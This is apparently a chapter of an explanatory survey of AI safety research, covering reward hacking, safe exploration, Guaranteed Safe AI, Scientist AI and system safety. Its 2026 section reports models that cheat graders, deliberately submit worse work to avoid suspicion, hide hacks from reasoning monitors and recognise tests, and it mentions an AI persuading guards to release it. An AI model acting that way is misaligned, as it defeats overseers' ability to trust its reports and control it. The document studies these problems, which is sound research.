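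Amodei and colleagues also consider penalizing an agent's ability to cause side effects. A robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to spill it. This is close to Kletz's advice to chemical plants to keep smaller amounts of dangerous material on site. But the best-known measure of an agent's influence, called empowerment, counts how many distinguishable results the agent can bring about, not how much harm they do. A button that cuts off power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it adds only $\log_2 2=1$ bit. A robot penalized for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

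Researchers could at least test such ideas. One task in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds, requires an agent to reach a location without irreversibly changing its surroundings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which describes the task, concludes that to avoid side effects, an agent must understand the value of everything around it relative to the importance of its task. If that is right, even protecting the vase requires solving the problem of describing human values, which Friendly AI had left unsolved.

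### The other four problems

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. In a real case, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that keeps time, and the program instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

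Amodei and colleagues blame reward hacking on general causes more than on careless designers. One cause is that the robot sees the office only through its sensors, so the designer has to reward what the sensors show. Another is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but one rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. A capable agent could also tamper with the device that computes its reward, or put pressure on the person who gives the reward.

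None of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggest covers every case. A cap on the reward discourages extreme schemes but doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. Designers could also set a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploits it. But they warn that a capable enough agent might recognize the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

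Scalable oversight is a problem when people know what they want a system to do but can't check its work often enough. An office-cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object. One proposal is for people to evaluate a small share of its work in detail, say 100 jobs out of 1,000, while the robot learns which easier-to-check signals predict their evaluations. These signals might include the amount of visible dirt or a person's answer to "is the room clean?" If the robot hid dirt under the rug, these signals would become less reliable, but a detailed inspection would reveal the hidden dirt.

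Safe exploration concerns the experiments an agent makes while it learns. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet is a very bad idea. Programmers can guard against known dangers if there are only a few, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They can't foresee every danger for an agent that runs a power grid. They can let an agent practise in a simulator, or in conditions that give it time to recover from any mistake, such as flying a drone high above the ground.

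Distributional shift occurs when a system operates in conditions that differ from those in training. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap. Worse, such systems often give no sign that their outputs are unreliable. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognition programs trained on clean recordings give wrong answers to noisy ones with high confidence.

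One statistical correction gives each training example $x$ the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0$ is how common such cases were in training and $p^*$ is how common they are in use. If pets appear in 1% of the training cases but 20% of the offices, each case with a pet counts $0.20/0.01=20$ times. If no pets appeared in training, the method has no such examples to reweight. It also assumes that the right answer in a given case stays the same in the new setting. Nobody can test this assumption without knowing the right answers there, so the method can fail without anyone noticing.

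### Safety as ordinary research

The argument for Friendly AI depended on premises about superintelligence, but a robot can break a vase whether or not those premises are true. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussions. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and said that it was essential to ground concerns about AI in real machine learning research. The paper proposes experiments for each problem, many of which a student could run in a simulator. For example, an agent could move a block past vases that are rearranged each time, so that it can't memorize the course. Such an experiment can show that an idea doesn't work, whereas claims about a machine that nobody knew how to build could hardly be tested. Burden describes a turn from mostly theoretical to increasingly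 empirical work after 2014.

Yampolskiy wanted proof that a system is safe. Amodei and colleagues observe that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning, and they hope, more modestly, to prevent incidental harm or at least put a bound on it.

Amodei and colleagues still look for safety where the earlier writers did, in the system itself. All five problems come from its objective or its training, and most of the remedies change one or the other. People appear mainly as the source of rewards and correct answers. The paper does say that a good method for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing, or careful thought about how each system might fail where people use it, but it says little about who should do this work. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticized it for paying too little attention to how real accidents happen.

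### Why researchers adopted the word

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was narrower than the 2015 agenda but broader than what many people had meant by "AI safety", and the AI researcher David Krueger thinks this breadth was strategic. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger writes that the term came into use around 2015 to make work on existential risk respectable. By his account, people broadened the subject to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites the paper as an example. Krueger was close to these events, since Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on the paper, but he presents the motive as his own reading and doesn't quote anyone who had it.

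The phrase "AI safety" is older than the paper. Hibbard used it in 2003 and Yampolskiy in 2011. On 11 January 2015 an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), described Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as "AI safety researchers". Four days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research that the open letter had called for and, according to Stop Killer Robots, explained that "AI safety is important". Amodei and colleagues mention that public discussions often refer to accident risk as "AI safety". They took a term that people already associated with superintelligence and applied it to cleaning robots and speech recognition, so Krueger seems to be right that the term broadened.

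Some evidence also supports the motive. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four of the White House's AI symposia in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, an interview about the paper, Conn (2016) recalled how often researchers there insisted on talking only about short-term issues. Anyone worried about superintelligence had good reason to look for a more acceptable subject. Two of the paper's authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work.

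All this is also consistent with the paper's stated reason, that practical research on existing systems will probably help against both short-term and long-term risks. A person can believe that and also welcome the respectability. The evidence shows that the term's meaning broadened, but it doesn't establish why.

The broadening was only partly successful. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) reported that AI safety had regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own, and they still traced the field to the fear that AI would escape human control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, from the same year, calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark but defines the field as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence.

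### "Alignment" and "existential safety"

As "safety" came to cover more, people who were mainly worried about existential risk looked for narrower words, such as "alignment". In the 2015 priorities, Russell and colleagues still put "aligning" in quotation marks when they discussed how to give powerful AI systems human values. They thought it might be impractical to write those values down. Even translating the law literally into a goal for a machine was far beyond the methods of the time, and it would have worked badly because lawmakers rely on people to interpret their rules flexibly. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk.

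The word "alignment" could take on a broader meaning, because a program that schedules meetings can also be aligned or misaligned with what its users intend, even though nobody's survival depends on it.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and Krueger, used the more explicit term "existential safety." According to Krueger, people popularized the term to fight the same dilution of "AI safety" that had seemed useful a few years earlier. Unlike "alignment," which describes a property of the AI, "existential safety" specifies the harm to be prevented but not its cause, so it also covers dangers that don't come from one AI system with the wrong goals. Critch and Krueger gave particular attention to AI that serves many people with different interests, and connected this problem to the section on law and ethics in the 2015 priorities, subjects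 that *Concrete Problems* had left out.

Other researchers kept the word "safety" and broadened its meaning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, first published in 2021, as giving safety a wider scope than *Concrete Problems* did, because it added the monitoring of AI systems and their systemic effects.

The result confuses even specialists. Krueger reports that many people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the term also covers much else and researchers still dispute what the field should include. One researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years ago.

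### Reward hacking in 2026

Ten years after the paper, reward hacking is a familiar problem in products people use. Companies train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores the results. Some models have learned to cheat the grader and hide the cheating. Anthropic documented a case in which its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

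A model that seeks a high score behaves identically to one that aims to do the job as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then got a programming task that forced them to choose between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior must come from what they learned about the grader and the leaders.

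The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of one training run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when they said it rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 9% is in a way as worrying as the 87%, because it suggests that the late version was honest largely when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

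This training run was for capabilities and included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. A broader set of 14 programming tests also showed a rising tendency to side with the grader, though its strength varied across tests.

Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding training cases in which the reward and the real goal favor different behavior will be enough to fix a bad objective. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on the new cases too, so training on them won't change it.

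Punishing a model for what it writes while it reasons can lead it to hack more and mention its hacks less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

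If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones went from about 11 to

$$126\times 0.364\approx 46.$$

Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while the number of hidden hacks quadrupled.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This matters to users whatever the cause, but it is weaker evidence about what the models would do when nobody is checking, because some models can tell when they are being tested. In one of the examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model identified a stated preference of the grader as a trap and did what OpenAI's leaders wanted instead. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016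 that a capable agent might recognize a trip wire in this way.

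## Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI, two proposals for safety by design

A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during tests, and any model can fail in a case no tester tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) conclude from such cases that tests alone will not be enough for the most powerful systems. They want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

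Yampolskiy demanded proof of safety in 2011, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain what such a proof would consist of. Yoshua Bengio, one of the 17 authors, also leads work on Scientist AI, a separate proposal that tries to make an AI safe by giving it no goals.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Take a laboratory machine that makes DNA to order, with an AI system that decides which orders to accept. Some sequences could help a customer build a dangerous virus. A Guaranteed Safe AI system needs three things:

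- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. Here it would relate DNA sequences to disease.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of an accepted order contributing to a pathogen stays below some limit.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

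If $W$ is the world model and $S$ the specification, the guarantee has the form

$$P_W(\text{the system violates } S)\le\varepsilon.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not specify a level. They also want developers to publish their assumptions so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

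Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' own models. 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
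| Specification (levels 0–7) | 0: none. 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language that an unreadable AI interprets | 3: handwritten rules for a few simple properties. 4: formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms. 5: rules that AI assembles from parts that people have audited | 6: handwritten rules for broad safety properties. 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
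| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 0: none. 1–3: improvised, standardized or randomized tests | 4–5: automated searches for inputs that cause failures. 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 8: a search with a known limit on what remains unchecked. 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Levels can differ within one system. For instance, engineers could model a car's sensors very rigorously and the pedestrians around it only loosely. The top specification level, which covers everything people want, would require solving the problem that Friendly AI left open.

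People don't have to understand a level 9 proof to rely on it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for an AI that nobody can interpret, provided that what it does passes verification. They suspect that describing the world will often be easier than describing the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than the strategy of a strong player.

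Calling this "safety by design" is therefore slightly misleading, because the designers plan for safety from the start but the AI itself may be as dangerous as before. In the engineers' terms, the verifier is a very strict added safeguard.

### What the guarantee is worth

The proof holds only if the world model and the specification are right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows in that case, and $\delta$ the probability that the model or the specification is wrong. If either is wrong, the proof gives no protection, and in the worst case harm is certain. The real probability of harm is then at most

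$$(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon+\delta\times 1\;\le\;\varepsilon+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $\delta$ at 1%, the sum is $0.000001+0.01=0.010001$, or about 1%. A stronger proof that made $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller would leave the sum at about 1%, while halving $\delta$, the chance that the model is wrong, would reduce it to about 0.5%.

This is a worst case. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in ten, the risk would be about 0.1%. But that one-in-ten figure would be an estimate made outside the proof, as $\delta$ is. In intrinsically safe wiring, $\delta$ is small because engineers have measured how much energy ignites each gas. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model of how people respond to advice.

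Dalrymple and colleagues make a related calculation for a system that acts step by step. If the world model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most $\delta$, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta$ at 0.01%, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000.

That supports two of their practical suggestions. Operators could approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They could also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a simpler backup ready, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply be switched off. Hansson gives the same reason for fitting lifeboats to an almost unsinkable ship, which is that the calculation may contain a mistake.

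### Biology, people and the meaning of harm

How small $\delta$ can get depends on the subject. Physics is the best case, since its theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and the most ambitious version of the proposal would derive world models from physical laws. But as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from data, with a margin for what the data leave out.

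Designers of the DNA machine could avoid this problem by proving that it never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues count machines of this kind among the easier early targets, and the proof would need hardly any biology. But it wouldn't prevent the machine from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list. To prevent that, the world model would have to predict whether a sequence nobody has studied would cause disease.

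Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose a world model that lists things people might do, without predicting which they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every one of them.

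This works if the set is small. Suppose that a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and, to keep the sum simple, reacts instantly. If pedestrians never step out less than 5 metres ahead, the car can guarantee to stop from

$$\sqrt{2\times 7\times 5}\approx 8.4\text{ metres per second},$$

or about 30 km/h. If they may step out 1 metre ahead, the limit falls to about 13 km/h, and a car that allows for everything a pedestrian could do will never move. The designers have to exclude some behaviour, and whatever they exclude becomes part of $\delta$. A chatbot's users might do almost anything with its advice, so a guarantee that covered all of it would probably forbid the chatbot to answer.

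A more general objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only what matters to one harmful plan, while a guarantee must cover every way the harm could happen.

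Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is true and a good reason to write world models, but stating the assumptions doesn't make $\delta$ smaller.

The specification can be wrong too. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could forbid only advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of such a system. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a capable AI optimizes against it, which is Goodhart's law again. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of good behaviour, and that AI can help by proposing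 specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. They add that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear, although nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

### An AI that explains and predicts

In Guaranteed Safe AI, the AI may have any goals, because the verifier stops it from acting on the bad ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose building an AI with no goals. They trace the most severe risks to agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals. An AI is more of an agent the more it has of intelligence, goals, and what they call affordances, the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

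Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent without having goals. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how the world turns out. Bostrom had argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, and Bengio's proposal extends this to having no goal.

The system has two components. One produces theories that explain the data, and the other answers questions by weighing the theories according to how probable they are. Suppose somebody asks whether a new drug will injure a patient. A theory with a probability of 70% puts the risk at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a probability of 30% puts it at 20%. The answer is

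$$0.7\times 0.001+0.3\times 0.2\approx 6\%.$$

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have answered 0.1%. The combined answer also includes the less likely theory, so it is more cautious when there is little evidence.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, and may pick up those people's aims. Further training rewards them for answers that users or graders like. Scientist AI departs from both practices. First, a preparation step turns most text into records of who stated what. If a web page contains the sentence "I must never be switched off", the system learns that somebody wrote this and tries to explain why, but has no reason to repeat it as its own view. Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, so it can't improve its score by influencing events.

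Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely, and checking the actions of other AI systems. To check an agent's proposed action, Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a separate program blocks it if the estimate is too high. They expect agents to become less safe with more computing power, but they expect Scientist AI to become safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings it closer to that solution.

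The Scientist AI proposal describes understanding as "intrinsically safer than acting". This is closer to Kletz's advice for chemical plants than to anything in Friendly AI, because the design treats goals as the hazard and leaves them out. But when Scientist AI checks an agent, the agent still has goals, so the hazard remains and Scientist AI becomes another safeguard.

### Could goals appear anyway?

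A system can acquire goals that nobody gave it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They sort all possible predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

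$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the risk is at most one in a million.

The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra if $C$ has a limit, so the result depends on the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the only harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires Scientist AI to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$.

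They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. But a critic would deny that they are, since a single hidden goal could cause all 10,000 at once. If one predictor in a million had such a goal, $R$ would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalizes wrong answers but doesn't reward the harm they lead to, so nothing in it favours the predictors with hidden goals. This does differ from the reinforcement learning that taught o3 to side with its grader. But they acknowledge that nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

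Another worry is that the system might leave something it has learned out of its answers. Bengio and colleagues require it to support its answers with statements in ordinary language and to give each statement a probability, so that people can inspect the reasoning. Training also penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. The researchers admit that this is a partial solution, because the network might encode information that no sentence expresses.

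The guarantee is also narrower than the word "safe" suggests, because it compares the predictor with the best conclusions anyone could draw from its data, not with the truth. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfectly honest predictor will approve it. The product $C\times R$ therefore corresponds to $\varepsilon$, and the total risk must also include the chance that the data do not reveal a hazard, just as it included $\delta$ before.

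### When people act on the answers

A system without goals still changes the world if people act on its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge. Drivers take another route, so the jam never forms and the forecast turns out to be wrong. A forecast can also come true because people believe it. If the system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

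In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes any way to steer events by choosing a forecast, but drivers would then hear about a jam that their reaction to the forecast will prevent. In the 2026 paper, the predictor instead estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and separate software looks for an announcement that would still be accurate once people had heard it. For the bank, forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of failure might both qualify. The software then chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the safer outcome.

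This seems sensible for the bank, but the choice of announcement decides whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues have moved that choice from the predictor to a rule that somebody has to write. People can at least read and dispute the rule, which they can't do with a hidden goal.

The same software can withhold an answer that would make some specified harm much more likely. It compares the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with and without the answer. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. But 20 answers that each add 0.4 would all pass. If their effects simply added up, the odds would rise by a factor of $e^{8}\approx 2{,}980$, and the chance of harm would go from 0.1% to about 75%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also set a limit for the whole series, which could work as a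 risk budget that each answer partly uses up. The method relies on silence being the cautious choice, which may not hold in a hospital, where blocking a drug dose can leave a patient untreated.

Finally, the system's lack of goals may protect people from the AI, but it doesn't stop them from using it to harm one another, because a user can supply the goals. Someone who wants to build a weapon could ask the system what to do, do it, report the result and ask again. The person and the predictor together then form an agent, although the predictor still has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025, and they proposed technical checks, security around the system, and law, all of which are added safeguards.

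### LawZero and Safeguarded AI in 2026

LawZero opened in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the mathematical argument, calls the argument a formal safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The announcement promises "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but it also states that the argument depends on assumptions and does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that contain the predictor, a kind of agent LawZero is already researching.

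The work is at an early stage. The paper lists requirements for the step that turns text into records of who stated what, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The proposed experiments would test the assumptions. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

Guaranteed Safe AI had a larger test in Britain. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of persuading the world to use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

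ARIA has since given up much of that plan. AI advanced faster than expected, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI to building general verification tools, and cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Its main application is now cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million of the programme's £59 million budget. The programme is due to end in 2027.

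The new goal is resilience, society's ability to withstand harms that nobody prevented. Ammann wants AI to produce secure software and infrastructure, so that society can better cope with powerful AI that no gatekeeper controls. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems that pass through it, so the change of plan doesn't show that the mathematics failed. Dalrymple and colleagues had warned in 2024 that technical solutions would not be enough unless the whole world adopted them.

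### Proofs about software

In 2024 the labour of writing proofs seemed a serious obstacle, because proving even simple properties of programs required rare specialists. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would take over the work, and by late 2026 it largely had. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working mostly by itself, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

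People can accept such a proof without trusting Claude. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their mistakes do no damage. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied the same method to software in October. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs share. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. Such tests cover only the inputs that are run, whereas a proof covers all inputs within its limits. According to Smith's *Claude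 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. Reading them at one line a second would take almost six years without a break, so they belong at level 9 of the verifier scale, not level 10.

The exact scope is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 particular ways into the code, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI are all present:

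- The world model describes a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
- The specification is that the program exits normally.
- The verifier is the proof checker.

The chance of failure within the model is zero, so all the remaining risk lies in $\delta$. A real chip may differ from its description, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. The specification also leaves a lot out, since a program that turned every medical scan into a blank page would satisfy it as long as it never crashed.

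As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove matters more. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help write these too, but how to check the result is less clear. A summary on ScienceToStartup reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in one benchmark, while a stricter automatic comparison also accepted 81.3%. A proof checker can't show which figure is more accurate, because it can't test whether a specification matches what the programmer wanted.

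### Proofs about an AI's own conduct

Claude wrote these proofs, but they are about other programs, not Claude itself. Those programs have fixed code, and each of their instructions has an exact meaning. Claude could write a flawless proof and still give someone dangerous medical advice. To rule that out, a proof would need a definition of dangerous advice and a model of the people who ask for advice.

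Some AI systems lie between these extremes. A neural network that controls a power grid acts on physical quantities, and engineers can state the result they want, such as a stable grid. A direct proof may be too difficult, but AI can search for a *certificate*, a mathematical function whose existence implies the result. A simple example is the total energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, which depends on the ball's height and speed. This energy is lowest when the ball lies still at the bottom, and friction keeps reducing it until then. If a program confirms both facts, it has proved that the ball will settle at the bottom, without having to calculate the ball's path. Ammann hopes to extend such methods to controllers too complicated for ordinary proofs. This would guarantee something about what an AI does, but only for one job that engineers can describe in numbers.

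For a general-purpose agent, it is more practical to prove something about its surroundings. One ARIA-funded project is about containing AI agents. A proof that the container's code has no exploitable faults would rule out one means of escape, even for an agent with bad goals. The proof would not cover the messages that the container lets through, and Yampolskiy and Fox warned that an AI might persuade its guards to let it out.

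## System safety and the search for causes beyond the AI model

A program can meet its specification and still cause an accident if the specification leaves something out. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft designed to slow its fall with engines and switch them off when it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements didn't mention these signals, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly. According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

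The legs and the software both met their requirements. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) calls the loss a component interaction accident, because it came from how the parts worked together. Making either part more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. Leveson is a pioneer of system safety, the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations.

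### Accidents as failures of control

Safety analysts have traditionally divided a machine into parts, estimated how often each part fails, and combined the estimates. This works if the parts fail independently. In 2013 two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut off power to the valves.

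Suppose a battery and a smoke system each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million ($0.001\times 0.001$). If a battery failure always disables the smoke system, both fail on one flight in 1,000, which is a thousand times as often, even though each part is as reliable as before.

Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a *process model*, its working picture of what is going on. Controllers have to keep the system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when they fail to, often because a process model is wrong.

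For example, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The system would not engage reverse thrust until those switches showed that the plane was down, because reverse thrust is dangerous in the air. The pilots assumed that reverse thrust would work as usual and raised engine power to stop faster. The plane accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment. The automation's model of the plane and the pilots' were both wrong, and the safeguard against reverse thrust in the air helped cause the crash.

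Leveson's idea of control also includes regulation, insurance, courts and workplace culture. She defines safety broadly too, as the absence of accidents. An accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss, which may be of money, information or a scientific mission as well as of life. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses count. This lets one method cover both injuries and privacy, but two groups can analyse the same machine and disagree about whether it is safe because they listed different losses.

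### A hazard analysis of a triage assistant

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It could be applied, for example, to an emergency department where a language model reads each new patient's symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. A triage nurse then confirms or changes the suggestion.

The analysis begins with the hospital, its patients and its staff listing losses, which might include death, injury and leaked medical records. They then look for hazards in the department as a whole, such as a patient waiting longer than their condition allows.

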